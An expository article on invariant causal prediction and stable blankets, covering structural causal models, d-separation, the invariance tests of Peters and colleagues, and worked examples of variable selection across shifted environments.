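# Invariant causal prediction and stable blankets for prediction under distribution shift

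## Prediction across environments, interventions and causal graphs

Invariant causal prediction and the stable blanket are statistical ideas for choosing variables when predictions must stay accurate in settings where no data has been collected yet. Both start from a response Y, the outcome to predict, and predictor variables X1, X2 and so on, the measured quantities used to predict it. A regression fits a prediction function, which estimates Y from the predictor variables. The usual justification for trusting this function assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, a function with small training errors can have large errors on the new cases. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, searches for variables whose relation to Y stays the same across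 settings and infers causes of Y from them. The stable blanket, from Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2021) in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, adds any other variables that help predict Y without losing that stability.

Workflows and patient populations differ between hospitals, as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*. A variable that looks important in a clinical study of several hospitals can therefore be useless at another hospital. Suppose one hospital orders a certain scan only for patients who are already doing badly. Having had the scan predicts a bad outcome at that hospital, but predicts nothing at a hospital that scans everybody.

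An environment is a setting in which the data follow one fixed distribution, such as a hospital, a country or one of several successive blocks of time in an economic series. Bühlmann (2018) gives these examples in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* and distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger class in which the prediction has to work, such as all the other countries or every future state of the economy. Data from ten countries cannot by themselves show what happens in an eleventh, so any guarantee needs an assumption about how environments may differ. Most of this section builds up to one such assumption.

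### Shifts in X and shifts in Y given X

The joint distribution of predictor variables X and response Y has two factors, the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, and either can change. Statisticians call a change in only the distribution of X covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them, and adds that covariate shift is the natural assumption where X causes Y. Under covariate shift, the function to be estimated stays the same, but the fitted function may be inaccurate for new cases that lie where there were few training data.

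A change in the distribution of Y given X is worse, because even a perfect fit to the old data is then wrong for the new data, so collecting more of the old data does not help. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour, both of which correlate with claims. Customers who can query the insurer's price may change either one to get a cheaper quote. Installing safety features changes both the predicted and the true risk, but choosing another colour changes only the prediction. Among customers who have changed colour for this reason, colour therefore no longer relates to claims as it did in the training data.

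*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in Y given X were the most common kind. Five datasets is a small sample, but *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives a plausible reason for the pattern. People label images consistently wherever the images come from, whereas tables tend to lack relevant variables and to have hidden confounders, which are unmeasured common causes of the predictor variables and the response. If that is right, tabular data would often violate an assumption in the basic theory of the methods here, that Y shares no hidden cause with its predictor variables.

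Which of the two kinds of shift occurs depends on the choice of variables, and these methods rely on that. If the insurer drops colour from its model, the customers' repainting no longer changes the relation between Y and the remaining variables. One can therefore ask which subset of the predictor variables has a fixed relation to Y, and answering that requires a model of how the data arise.

### Structural causal models and the running example

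A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, its direct effects are its children, and all its effects, direct or indirect, are its descendants. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model, because adding a mediating variable may make a direct cause indirect. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children, and we assume here that it has no cycles.

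This section uses one small model throughout. Its noises e1, eY, e2 and e3 are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Variable | Baseline | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | e1 | e1 | 2 + e1 |
| Y | X1 + eY | X1 + eY | X1 + eY |
| X2 | Y + e2 | Y + s + e2 | Y + 3 + e2 |
| X3 | Y + e3 | Y + e3 | Y + e3 |

X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 and X3 are its children. In version A, the environments differ only in s, the amount by which they shift X2. Version B compares the baseline with an environment that shifts X1 by 2 and X2 by 3. The model adapts a toy example from Pfister and colleagues. Their printed equations also add the shift to X3, which does not fit their remark that X3 helps a prediction generalize, so the model here adds no shift to X3.

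These shifts are interventions, which replace one or more of the equations and leave the others unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), someone pours kerosene on a gas grill and lights it with a match. The flame no longer depends on the gas level or the igniter, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame as before.

Interventions differ in how much of a variable's equation they change. Judea Pearl's "do-intervention" sets the variable to a fixed value, such as X2 = 5, which removes the arrow from Y to X2. A gentler intervention keeps the equation's form and changes its noise, by shifting it (X2 = Y + 3 + e2) or scaling it (X2 = Y + 2e2). An intervention may also change the mechanism itself, for instance to X2 = −Y + e2 or to an equation with additional parents. Peters and colleagues also consider interventions that disturb many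 variables at once, as gene knockouts with off-target effects do. Their method requires that the environment leave the equation for Y unchanged, but it does not require knowing which variables the environment has changed.

For a regression at baseline, the best prediction function is the average (X1 + X2 + X3)/3, because X1, X2 and X3 each differ from Y by one unit-variance noise and the three noises are independent. Its risk, the expected loss in one environment (here the mean squared error), is 1/3. Predicting Y by X1 alone has a risk of 1.

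In version A, the shift raises every prediction of the three-variable rule by s/3 while Y doesn't change, so the risk becomes 1/3 + s²/9. Once the shift exceeds about 2.45, this rule does worse than the one that leaves out both children, and at s = 3 its risk is 4/3. The risk is also 4/3 in version B. The extra shift of X1 by 2 doesn't add to it, because Y rises with X1 and the prediction rises by the same amount. In simulated data from Pfister and colleagues, a regression on all predictor variables is likewise biased in a new environment, while one on the direct causes is unbiased there but less precise.

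Pooling data from several environments reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Pfister and colleagues analyze the case where only X1 and X2 are available. If V is the variance of the shift across the pooled environments, least squares gives X1 the coefficient (1 + V)/(2 + V) and X2 the coefficient 1/(2 + V). The X2 coefficient approaches zero only as V grows without limit. With equal amounts of data at s = 0 and s = 3, V is 2.25 and the coefficients are about 0.76 and 0.24. In a later environment with s = 10, the pooled model, including its fitted intercept, predicts values that are too high by 2 on average.

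### Reading independence off the graph

The arithmetic was easy because the equations were given. In practice they are unknown, so d-separation is more useful. It is a graphical rule for determining which variables are independent given which others. To apply it to environments, Kühne and colleagues draw the environment as an extra node E with no parents and an arrow into every variable whose equation it changes. With E added, Version A contains one example of each pattern the rule distinguishes.

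The path X1 → Y → X3 is a chain. X1 and X3 are correlated, but once Y is known, X1 provides no further information about X3. The path X2 ← Y → X3 is a fork. X2 and X3 are correlated through their common cause, Y, and are also independent given Y.

A collider is a variable where two arrows meet, such as X2 in E → X2 ← Y, and there the behaviour reverses. In version A, knowing the environment helps in guessing Y only if one also knows X2. Suppose X1 = 0 and X2 = 3. The best guess at Y is 1.5 at baseline, but 0 in the environment with s = 3, because the shift accounts for all of X2. The best guess differs for the same measurements, so the distribution of Y given X changes between the environments.

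A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. When Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. In a structural causal model with independent noises, variables that Z d-separates are independent given Z. This is the Markov condition.

The converse can fail. The completeness half of the theorem in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) states only that if Z leaves a path open, some model on that graph makes the two variables dependent. Other models on the graph may leave them independent. Suppose X1 raised Y by one unit directly and lowered it by one unit through a mediator. The effects would cancel, and X1 and Y would be independent despite two open paths. Faithfulness is the assumption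 that the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies. In linear models, the coefficients that violate it form a set of measure zero, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. But effects can also nearly cancel, which can be hard to distinguish from exact cancellation in a small sample.

D-separation also shows which variables are useful for predicting Y in a single environment. The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of predictors that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to Y. Without hidden variables, it consists of Y's parents, its children, and the children's other parents. The other parents help because they explain some of the variation in the children. If some X4 also affected X2, for example, knowing X4 would let one subtract its contribution to X2 and get a clearer indication of Y from what was left. In the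 running example, the Markov blanket is {X1, X2, X3}, the set used by the rule that predicted better at baseline but worse after the shift. The Markov blanket gives the lowest possible risk within one environment, as Kühne and colleagues note, but it may contain children of Y whose equations change with the environment.

### Autonomy and invariant sets

The standard argument for expecting some things to stay fixed when the environment changes comes from econometrics. Trygve Haavelmo gave it in 1944 in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. He took the term "autonomy" and many of the ideas from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

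Haavelmo illustrates autonomy with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could establish a relation between throttle pressure and top speed that is accurate enough to use when driving. But the relation might no longer hold after a change in any working part. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are far more autonomous, because they hold for their part of the mechanism whatever happens in the rest.

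Formally, suppose we solve a system of equations so that some variables become functions of the others. The solved equations describe the data as well as the original ones. If one original equation then changes, the rest still hold, but the whole solved system is generally wrong. Haavelmo called relations that combine several of the original equations "confluent". The rule (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 is an example, since it combines the equations for Y, X2 and X3 and fails when the equation for X2 changes.

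Pearl's work later brought the principle into computer science, where it is often called modularity. Under modularity, replacing one structural equation leaves the others unchanged. This is an assumption about the world, and it can hold to different degrees. For Haavelmo, a relation is more autonomous the larger the class of possible structures in which it holds, and finding such relations takes factual knowledge as well as logic. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the same point using the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which invariance always holds relative to some set of changes. For example, children's cognitive mechanisms develop, but not arbitrarily fast.

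If the principle holds for Y, the conditional distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every environment. The equation for Y is Y = f(parents, eY). If no environment changes f or the distribution of eY, and eY is independent of the parents in every environment, then P(Y ≤ y | parents = x) = P(f(x, eY) ≤ y), which does not depend on the environment. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and the result does follow directly from the assumptions. In the running example, Y given X1 = x is normal with mean x and variance 1, however an environment changes X1, X2 or X3.

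The prediction error can still differ between environments. When Y is a function of its parents plus noise, as in the running example, the risk of the parent-based rule under squared loss is the noise variance in every environment. If instead Y were X1 + X1·eY, X1 would still be the right prediction of Y, but shifting X1 by 2 would raise the risk from 1 to 5.

The parents of Y are one example of an invariant set, which is a set S of predictor variables such that the distribution of Y given S is the same in every environment considered. If the environment is represented as a node E, this means that Y and E are independent given S. Pfister and colleagues require only that the conditional mean of Y given S be the same across environments. For example, if an environment only doubled the standard deviation of the noise in X1, the mean of Y would stay at 0 but its variance would rise from 2 to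 5, so the empty set would satisfy the condition on means but not the one on distributions.

In version B, d-separation leaves two invariant sets, {X1} and {X1, X3}, because an invariant set must include X1 to block the path E → X1 → Y and must exclude the collider X2. In version A, the environment directly affects only X2, so any set without X2 is invariant: {X1}, {X1, X3}, {X3} and the empty set. Haavelmo already knew that causal variables lead to invariance. According to Bühlmann, Peters and colleagues were the first to infer causes from invariance. Version A illustrates the difficulty they faced, since {X3} is invariant there even though X3 is an effect of Y.

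## How invariant causal prediction selects variables

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests every set of predictor variables for invariance and keeps only the variables that all the accepted sets share, because an effect of Y can form an invariant set by itself. The parents of Y also form an invariant set, so unless the test wrongly rejects that set, every variable ICP keeps is a parent of Y.

### The linear invariance assumption

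Peters and colleagues present the method mainly for linear models. They assume that a single equation describes the response in every environment:

Y = μ + γ1X1 + γ2X2 + … + γpXp + ε

The intercept μ and the coefficients γ are the same in every environment, and S* is the set of variables with nonzero coefficients. The error ε has mean zero, finite variance and the same distribution in every environment, and it is independent of the variables in S*. Its distribution can be unknown and need not be normal. The predictor variables can have any distribution, and it can differ between environments.

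Peters and colleagues deliberately stated this assumption without the word "causality". A structural causal model connects it to causes. Suppose that the equation for Y is linear, Y shares no hidden cause with its parents, and no environment intervenes on Y. Then the parents of Y satisfy the assumption, and γ contains their structural coefficients.

Users can often find out whether an environment includes an intervention on the response Y. In the yeast experiments that Peters and colleagues analyze, biologists deleted one known gene in each strain. When the response is the activity of a particular gene, the analysis leaves out the strain that lacks that gene. An economist who divides a time series into blocks has no record of interventions, and has to argue that nothing in the period changed the response's equation.

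Users need no such record for the other variables. The method's R package, documented in *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019), takes as data only the predictor variables, the response and a label that assigns each observation to an environment.

### Testing a set and intersecting the accepted sets

For each set S, the null hypothesis H(S) is that some choice of coefficients, all zero outside S, makes the equation above true in every environment, with an error that is independent of the variables in S and has the same distribution in every environment. H(S) is slightly stronger than the claim that S is an invariant set, because it also requires the relation to be linear.

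If the error is independent of the variables in S, the coefficients must be those of the least-squares regression of Y on S. H(S) therefore requires this regression to be the same in every environment, and its residuals to have the same distribution everywhere and to be independent of S. Comparing slopes alone is not enough. In a simulated example from Peters and colleagues, the regression of Y on a variable X4 has similar slopes in two environments, but the test still rejects {X4} because the residual variances differ.

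The procedure has three steps.

1. Test H(S) at level α for every set S, including the empty set and the full set.
2. Return the intersection of all the sets that the test accepts.
3. For each accepted set, compute a confidence region for the coefficients at level 1 − α, with zeros for the variables outside the set. Report the union of these regions.

The last step takes the union of the intervals from all accepted sets because the data do not identify which of these sets is S*. If any accepted set omits a variable, the interval for that variable includes zero.

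One pair of yeast genes illustrates the intersection. The activity of gene YMR321C varies more among the strains with deletions than among unmodified yeast, so the test rejects the empty set. Given the activity of YPL273W, no significant difference remains, so the test accepts the set that contains only YPL273W. After these two tests, ICP can return only YPL273W, or nothing if it also accepts some set without YPL273W.

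### The procedure on version B

The shifts in version B, 2 for X1 and 3 for X2, don't change any variances or covariances. So for each of the eight possible sets, the slopes and the residual variance are the same in both environments, and only the intercept can differ. With unlimited data, the test accepts exactly the sets whose intercept is the same in both.

| Set S | Regression of Y on S at baseline | Residual variance | Change in intercept | Accepted |
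|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 2 | 2 | no |
| {X1} | X1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| {X2} | 0.67 X2 | 0.67 | −1.33 | no |
| {X3} | 0.67 X3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| {X1, X2} | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | no |
| {X1, X3} | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X3 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| {X2, X3} | 0.4 X2 + 0.4 X3 | 0.4 | −0.8 | no |
| {X1, X2, X3} | 0.33 X1 + 0.33 X2 + 0.33 X3 | 0.33 | −1 | no |

The second environment raises X2 by 5 on average, 3 directly and 2 through X1 and Y. Regressing Y on {X2} gives a slope of 2/3, so the predicted Y rises by 3.33. Y itself rises by only 2, so the intercept has to fall by 1.33. With {X3}, X3 rises by 2 and the prediction by only 1.33, so the intercept has to rise by 0.67.

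ICP accepts {X1} and {X1, X3}, the same two sets that d-separation gave. Their intersection is {X1}, so ICP returns X1, which is the only parent of Y.

The coefficient of X1 is 1 in one accepted set and 0.5 in the other, so with unlimited data its interval runs from 0.5 to 1, which includes the true value of 1 and excludes zero. The interval for X3 runs from 0 to 0.5, and X2 has a coefficient of 0 in both sets. The R package also reports the value in each interval closest to zero as a cautious estimate. For X1 this would be 0.5, half the causal effect.

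ICP drops X3 even though the regression on {X1, X3} is just as stable between these environments and has half the residual variance. ICP is designed to find causes rather than the most accurate stable regression.

In version A, the empty set is invariant, so the intersection is empty and ICP selects no variables. The same happens when there is only one environment. Adding environments can only remove sets from the list of invariant sets, so with unlimited data the output can grow but never shrink.

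### Why the output rarely contains a false cause

Suppose that, for every S, the test rejects H(S) with probability at most α when H(S) is true. Then the output of ICP is a subset of S* with probability at least 1 − α. Since H(S*) is true, the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection contains only variables in S*.

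The union of confidence regions can miss the true coefficients only if the test rejects S* or the region computed for S* misses them. Each of these events has probability at most α, so the union covers the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. Setting α to 2.5% guarantees at least 95% coverage.

This theorem holds for any S* that satisfies the linear invariance assumption, whether or not its variables are parents of Y. In version B, it applies to {X1, X3} as well as to {X1}. Under the structural causal model, the parents of Y are one such set, which makes the output a claim about causes. If an environment has changed the equation for Y, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the parents.

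With ten predictor variables, there are 1,024 sets to test. Statisticians running that many tests usually make each one stricter, because at a level of 5% about one in twenty true hypotheses would be rejected by chance. ICP doesn't need this correction. Wrongly rejecting {X1, X3} in version B would still leave {X1} as the intersection. ICP can select X3 as a cause only if it wrongly rejects {X1}, and the probability of that error is at most α however many other tests it runs.

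Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, make the same point with a p-value for each variable, defined as the largest p-value among all the sets that omit it. They show that ICP selects exactly the variables whose p-value is at most α. S* omits every non-causal variable, so each non-causal variable's p-value is at least as large as that of S*. ICP therefore can't select any of them unless the p-value of S* is also at most α, and a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides α by the number of hypotheses, would only make ICP miss more causes.

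When the test rejects every set, Peters and colleagues return the empty set, whereas Li and Goeman return all the variables because no accepted set excludes any of them. Both conventions preserve the guarantee, because rejecting every set includes rejecting S*, an error that α already accounts for. But if the assumptions fail because an intervention on Y leaves no set invariant, Li and Goeman's convention would in a large sample name every variable as a cause, while the other would name none. Meinshausen's package more sensibly rejects the whole model and makes no causal statement if no set has a p-value above a cutoff, by default the larger of 0.01 and α.

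The guarantee limits false claims but not missed causes. It holds even if the supposed environments do not differ, as Bühlmann points out, but the output will then usually be empty.

### Two tests for a set

All of this requires a test that rarely rejects S*. Peters and colleagues propose two, Method I and Method II. Both check only part of H(S): whether the regression coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment. A set that satisfies H(S) also meets this weaker requirement, so the guarantee still holds. But the tests can accept sets that violate H(S). Suppose an environment replaced the normal noise in X1 with a coin toss between −1 and 1. The mean of Y would stay at 0 and its variance at 2. The empty set would pass even though the distribution of Y had changed shape, and ICP would return no variables.

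**Method I** leaves out one environment at a time. It regresses Y on S using data from all the other environments, predicts Y in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected. The test comes from Chow (1960), *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, which deals with whether additional observations belong to a regression already estimated.

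Let Z1 be the matrix of the variables in S, plus a column of ones for the intercept, for the n1 observations in the other environments. Z2 is the same matrix for the n2 observations in the environment left out, and D is the vector of their prediction errors. The test statistic is

F = DᵀV⁻¹D / (n2 σ̂²), with V = I + Z2(Z1ᵀZ1)⁻¹Z2ᵀ

where σ̂² is the residual variance estimated from the other environments. In V, the identity matrix I accounts for the noise in the new observations, and the other term for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If the errors are normal and the regression is the same everywhere, this statistic follows an F distribution with n2 and n1 − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where |S| is the number of variables in S. Method I rejects S if the p-value for any environment falls below α divided by the number of environments. Here a correction is necessary, because every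 environment gives S* another chance to fail.

V is an n2 × n2 matrix, so inverting it is slow in large samples. Peters and colleagues suggest using a random subsample of a few hundred observations, and the R package uses at most 200 by default. On the yeast data, Method I took about ten times as long as Method II even with a subsample of 1,000. Subsampling also has a statistical drawback, since it may discard the few observations that an intervention affected strongly.

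But the inversion is avoidable. Dufour (1980), in *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change*, gives an equivalent form of Chow's statistic:

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_1) / n2] / [RSS_1 / (n1 − |S| − 1)]

RSS_all is the sum of squared residuals from a regression on all the data, and RSS_1 is the sum from a regression on the n1 observations alone. The test needs only two ordinary regressions per environment, with no large matrix and no subsampling. A later implementation, Pfister's *R/linear_regressor.R*, still solves the large system and draws at most 1,000 observations from the environment it leaves out. So the slowness seems to come from how people have programmed Method I rather than the test itself.

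**Method II** regresses Y on S using the pooled data from all environments and computes the residuals. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean of its residuals with the mean of the residuals from all other environments, and an F-test compares the variances. Method II corrects each kind of test for the number of environments, doubles the smaller of the two resulting p-values, and rejects S if the result is below α.

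Method II needs only one regression per set. It is the default in the R package and the only option in causalicp, a Python implementation. It also extends easily to a yes-or-no response, where one can fit a logistic regression and compare the mean residuals. The method is approximate because it treats the fitted coefficients as the true ones.

The pooled fit also makes the difference between environments harder to detect. In version B, the intercept for {X2, X3} changes by −0.8. A regression on equal amounts of data from both environments partly absorbs this change in its slopes, which become 0.27 for X2 and 0.45 for X3. The mean residuals of the two environments then differ by only 0.24. With 50 observations per environment, this is about 1.8 standard errors, and Method II would usually accept {X2, X3}. Since that set shares no variables with {X1}, ICP would then select no variables. With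 200 observations per environment, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors, and Method II would nearly always reject {X2, X3}.

Method I has a different weakness. It uses Chow's test, which Dufour shows is equivalent to giving each new observation its own dummy variable and testing whether all the dummies' coefficients are zero. The test can therefore detect any pattern of deviations, but it is less sensitive to a shift of all observations by the same amount. For {X2, X3} with 200 observations per environment, the statistic would be around 1.24, below the threshold of about 1.32 for rejection at the 5% level. Method I would therefore miss this violation in many samples of that size, while Method II would rarely miss it.

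With either test, each additional predictor variable doubles the number of sets to test. An analysis of school data by Peters and colleagues involved 8,192 sets. Starting with the empty set can save computation, because if the test accepts it, the output is empty regardless of the other results. However, Meinshausen warns that stopping there invalidates the confidence intervals, except for judging whether a coefficient could be zero. Larger problems require narrowing down the variables first or using a faster search.

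### Merging environments and splitting a single sample

Users of ICP have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as an environment. They can merge two environments, for example, because if Y has the same distribution given its parents in both, it also has that distribution given its parents in the mixture. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds if they draw the boundaries between environments in the wrong place.

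Merging environments removes the differences between them. More sets may then be invariant, and with unlimited data the output can shrink but not grow. But each merged environment has more observations, so the tests are more likely to detect the differences that remain. Merging is clearly worthwhile in the yeast data, which have only one measurement for each of the 1,479 strains with a deletion. Peters and colleagues therefore merge roughly a thousand strains at a time into one environment and compare it with 160 unmodified samples.

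One can also merge in several ways and combine the results, but this requires a stricter α. Each grouping involves a new test of S*, so the argument for not correcting for the number of sets doesn't apply.

Peters and colleagues show that the reverse, splitting a sample from a single environment, is valid if the split depends only on a variable U that is not a descendant of Y. In a structural causal model, Y is independent of such a variable given Y's parents, so the distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every part of the sample. An easy way to find a suitable U is to choose something that happened before Y.

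For the school data, the response is whether a pupil completed a bachelor's degree, and U is the distance from the pupil's home to the nearest four-year college. Peters and colleagues split the pupils at the median distance of 10 miles. The distance precedes the degree, so the degree cannot affect it. But distance is not among their predictors, so they also have to assume that it has no direct influence on the response. Otherwise, every set of predictors would be missing a parent of the response. This assumption is open to doubt, since living near a college can make it cheaper to attend one.

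Splitting the data on a descendant of Y can make ICP select the wrong variables. In the running example, suppose we split the baseline data by whether X3 is positive. Among cases with X1 = 0, Y now averages 0.56 in one half and −0.56 in the other, so {X1} is no longer invariant. Every set that includes X3 is invariant, because once X3 is known, knowing which half a case is in adds no information about Y. The four sets without X3 are not invariant, so in a large sample ICP would return X3 as a cause of Y, although it is an effect.

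When the same data are split by whether X1 is positive, the four sets that include X1 are invariant, the other four are not, and ICP correctly returns X1. Each split gives ICP four invariant sets with one variable in common, and the tests cannot show which of the two answers is wrong. Identifying the wrong answer requires knowing from another source, such as the order of events, that X1 is not an effect of Y.

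## Which interventions reveal the causes, and why the answer is often empty

A procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy ICP's coverage guarantee. Whether ICP identifies any causes depends on which equations change across environments.

With a single environment, ICP returns nothing because H(S) holds trivially for the empty set. For that set, H(S) requires only that Y be a constant plus an error with the same distribution in every environment, and there is only one.

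With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the output but never shrink it. In a finite sample it can also shrink the output, because both tests that Peters and colleagues propose use a stricter threshold for each comparison as the number of environments grows. An extra environment does not help if it changes only a variable that is unrelated to all the others, because every set that was invariant before is still invariant.

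### Which parents ICP can find

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, work out exactly which parents ICP returns. They assume unlimited data, faithfulness, no hidden variables and no direct effect of the environment on Y. If we call the direct and indirect causes of Y its ancestors, ICP returns a parent of Y when at least one of these conditions holds, and otherwise omits it:

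- An environment changes the parent's own equation.
- An environment changes the equation of some other ancestor of Y, and the parent is also a direct cause of that ancestor.

A change in a parent's equation reaches Y along the path E → parent → Y. Only conditioning on the parent blocks that path, so every invariant set contains the parent.

The other condition involves a collider. Suppose the environment E changes Q, an ancestor of Y, and P is a direct cause of both Q and Y. Every invariant set must include Q, or a variable between Q and Y, to block the effect of E on Y through Q. But Q is a collider on the path E → Q ← P → Y, so including Q or one of its descendants opens this path. Only including P can close it again, so P is in every invariant set even if no environment changes P directly.

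### Experiments that reveal every parent

Peters and colleagues had already proved that any one of three experimental designs is enough for ICP to return all the parents. Their Theorem 2 assumes linear equations, normal noise, no hidden variables and one environment without interventions. The designs are:

- **Fixed values.** For each variable other than Y, some experiment sets that variable alone to a value different from its baseline mean.
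- **Single noise interventions.** For each variable other than Y, some experiment changes the noise of that variable alone. It can multiply the noise by a factor whose mean square is not 1, or add a shift that is random or has a nonzero mean.
- **Simultaneous noise interventions.** One experiment disturbs the noise of all variables other than Y at once, with a separate random factor or shift for each. The factors must have a continuous distribution. The coefficients in these variables' equations may change too.

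The proof for the single-variable designs is by contradiction. Suppose ICP accepted a set S that lacks a parent of Y. The residual from regressing Y on S is eY plus a weighted sum of other variables, with at least one nonzero weight. Among the variables with nonzero weights, at least one does not cause any of the others. The experiment on that variable changes its term in the residual but leaves the other terms unchanged, so the residual's distribution changes and S is not invariant.

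This argument does not assume faithfulness, so it needs an experiment on every variable. Under faithfulness, experiments on the parents would be enough. The difference matters less in practice than it seems, since someone who knew which variables were the parents would not need ICP. The simultaneous design looks the most practical of the three because it needs only one disturbed sample and no control over which variables the disturbance affects.

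### When one experiment is enough

Theorem 3 of the same paper requires much less, but only for certain graphs. Here is a small model with two parents, P and Q, and independent noises with mean 0 and variance 1:

P = eP, Q = P + eQ, Y = P + Q + eY

One possible experiment shifts Q by 2, and another shifts P by 2. Neither changes any slope or residual variance, so a set is invariant if its intercept stays the same.

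| Set | Regression of Y at baseline | Change in intercept, Q shifted | Change in intercept, P shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {P} | 2P | 2 | 0 |
| {Q} | 1.5Q | −1 | 1 |
| {P, Q} | P + Q | 0 | 0 |

Shifting Q leaves {P, Q} as the only invariant set, so ICP finds both parents from an experiment on one of them. Shifting P leaves both {P} and {P, Q} invariant, so ICP finds only P, the only variable in both sets.

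The theorem generalizes the experiment on Q. It applies when every other parent of Y has an arrow into a youngest parent, meaning one that does not cause any other parent. If the only intervention acts on the youngest parent, ICP returns all the parents for almost every choice of coefficients and noise variances, even if the analyst does not know which variable the experiment changed. The theorem requires the arrows because, if P did not affect Q, the set {Q} would also be invariant when Q shifts, and ICP would miss P.

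An experiment can reveal parents of Y without intervening on any of them. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) gives an example in which intervening on one indirect cause of Y reveals two parents. By the rule of Mogensen and colleagues, both parents must be direct causes of that indirect cause.

### When effects cancel

"Almost every choice" leaves out models in which effects cancel. Peters and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to reversing one sign in the model above, so that Q = −P + eQ. At baseline, P raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through Q:

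Y = P + (−P + eQ) + eY = eQ + eY

We now add two experiments. The first sets P to 0, so Q equals eQ and Y is again eQ + eY. The second sets Q to 0, so Y becomes eP + eY. In all three environments, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The empty set is therefore invariant, and ICP returns no parents, even though we intervened on each parent separately.

This does not contradict Theorem 2, which requires fixed values that differ from the baseline means, both of which are 0 here. If the experiments set P and Q to 1 instead, fixing P still has no effect on Y because of the cancellation, but fixing Q raises the mean of Y to 1, so the empty set fails. {P} and {Q} also fail because their slopes differ between environments, so ICP returns both parents.

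The counterexample works only if the coefficients cancel exactly, eP and eQ have equal variances, and the experimenter fixes Q at its mean. The last condition is plausible, since holding a variable at its usual level is a natural way to run an experiment. Exact cancellation is less plausible, but near-cancellation causes almost as much trouble. If Q were −0.9P + eQ, the variance of Y would be 2.01 at baseline and 2 in both experiments that fix a variable at 0. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly a million observations per environment.

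### An empty answer with good predictors available

In version A of the running example, no effects cancel, but the answer is still empty because the environments change only X2 and all four sets without X2, including the empty set, are invariant. More data or more values of the shift s would not help. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove that, in general, d-separation makes the empty set invariant exactly when no environment intervenes on an ancestor of Y.

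The empty answer is reasonable as a causal statement, because nothing in these environments distinguishes X1, which causes Y, from X3, which Y causes. But it is a poor answer for prediction. With no variables, the best prediction of Y is its mean, which has a risk of 2, while a regression on {X1, X3} has a risk of 0.5 in every environment, however large s becomes.

ICP returns the intersection of all accepted sets, so it drops any variable that one of them omits. That suits someone who wants to identify causes and would rather miss one than name a false one. But a replaceable variable can still be useful for prediction, and when two variables can replace each other, ICP drops both.

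ICP's output may not even be stable. Suppose Y has parents M and L, K is the only cause of L, and the environments shift both M and K. The sets {M, K} and {M, L} are invariant, and ICP returns their intersection, {M}. But {M} is not invariant, because the shift in K affects Y through L. If all coefficients are 1, shifting K by 3 moves Y by 3 but does not change a prediction from M, which adds 9 to the risk. Mogensen and colleagues show that this can happen even with unlimited data.

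### Choosing the next experiment

When experimenters can still collect data, they can address an empty answer by adding an environment that changes something upstream of Y. Gamella and Heinze-Deml do this iteratively. They run ICP, use the accepted sets to choose a variable, intervene on it, add the new sample and run ICP again. Only the sets accepted so far need another test. They run each round at level α/T to keep the coverage guarantee over T rounds.

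One of their strategies counts how often each variable appears in the invariant sets. They prove that an ancestor of Y appears in at least half of the sets that d-separation makes invariant, so a variable that appears in fewer than half is not a parent, and intervening on it would be wasted. Another strategy compares Y before and after an intervention on a variable. If the empty set is invariant between the two samples, that variable was not upstream of Y, and they never choose it again. A third strategy intervenes only on variables in the estimated Markov blanket of Y.

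In version A, X1 and X3 each appear in two of the four invariant sets and X2 in none, so the counting strategy would choose X1 or X3 next. An intervention on X1 would be enough to identify X1 as a cause, because every invariant set would then contain it. An intervention on X3 would leave the empty set and {X1} as the invariant sets. Y would not have changed, so the strategy that checks the empty set would discard X3, leaving X1 as the only candidate.

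Gamella and Heinze-Deml tested the strategies on 300 random linear models with 12 variables, using strong shifts and 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per intervention. Checking the empty set worked well at all three sample sizes. The Markov blanket strategy made fast progress at first but often stalled, because its estimate of the blanket could omit a parent, and it then never selected that parent as a target. Choosing targets at random was slow at first but was the most robust option when the number of experiments was unlimited.

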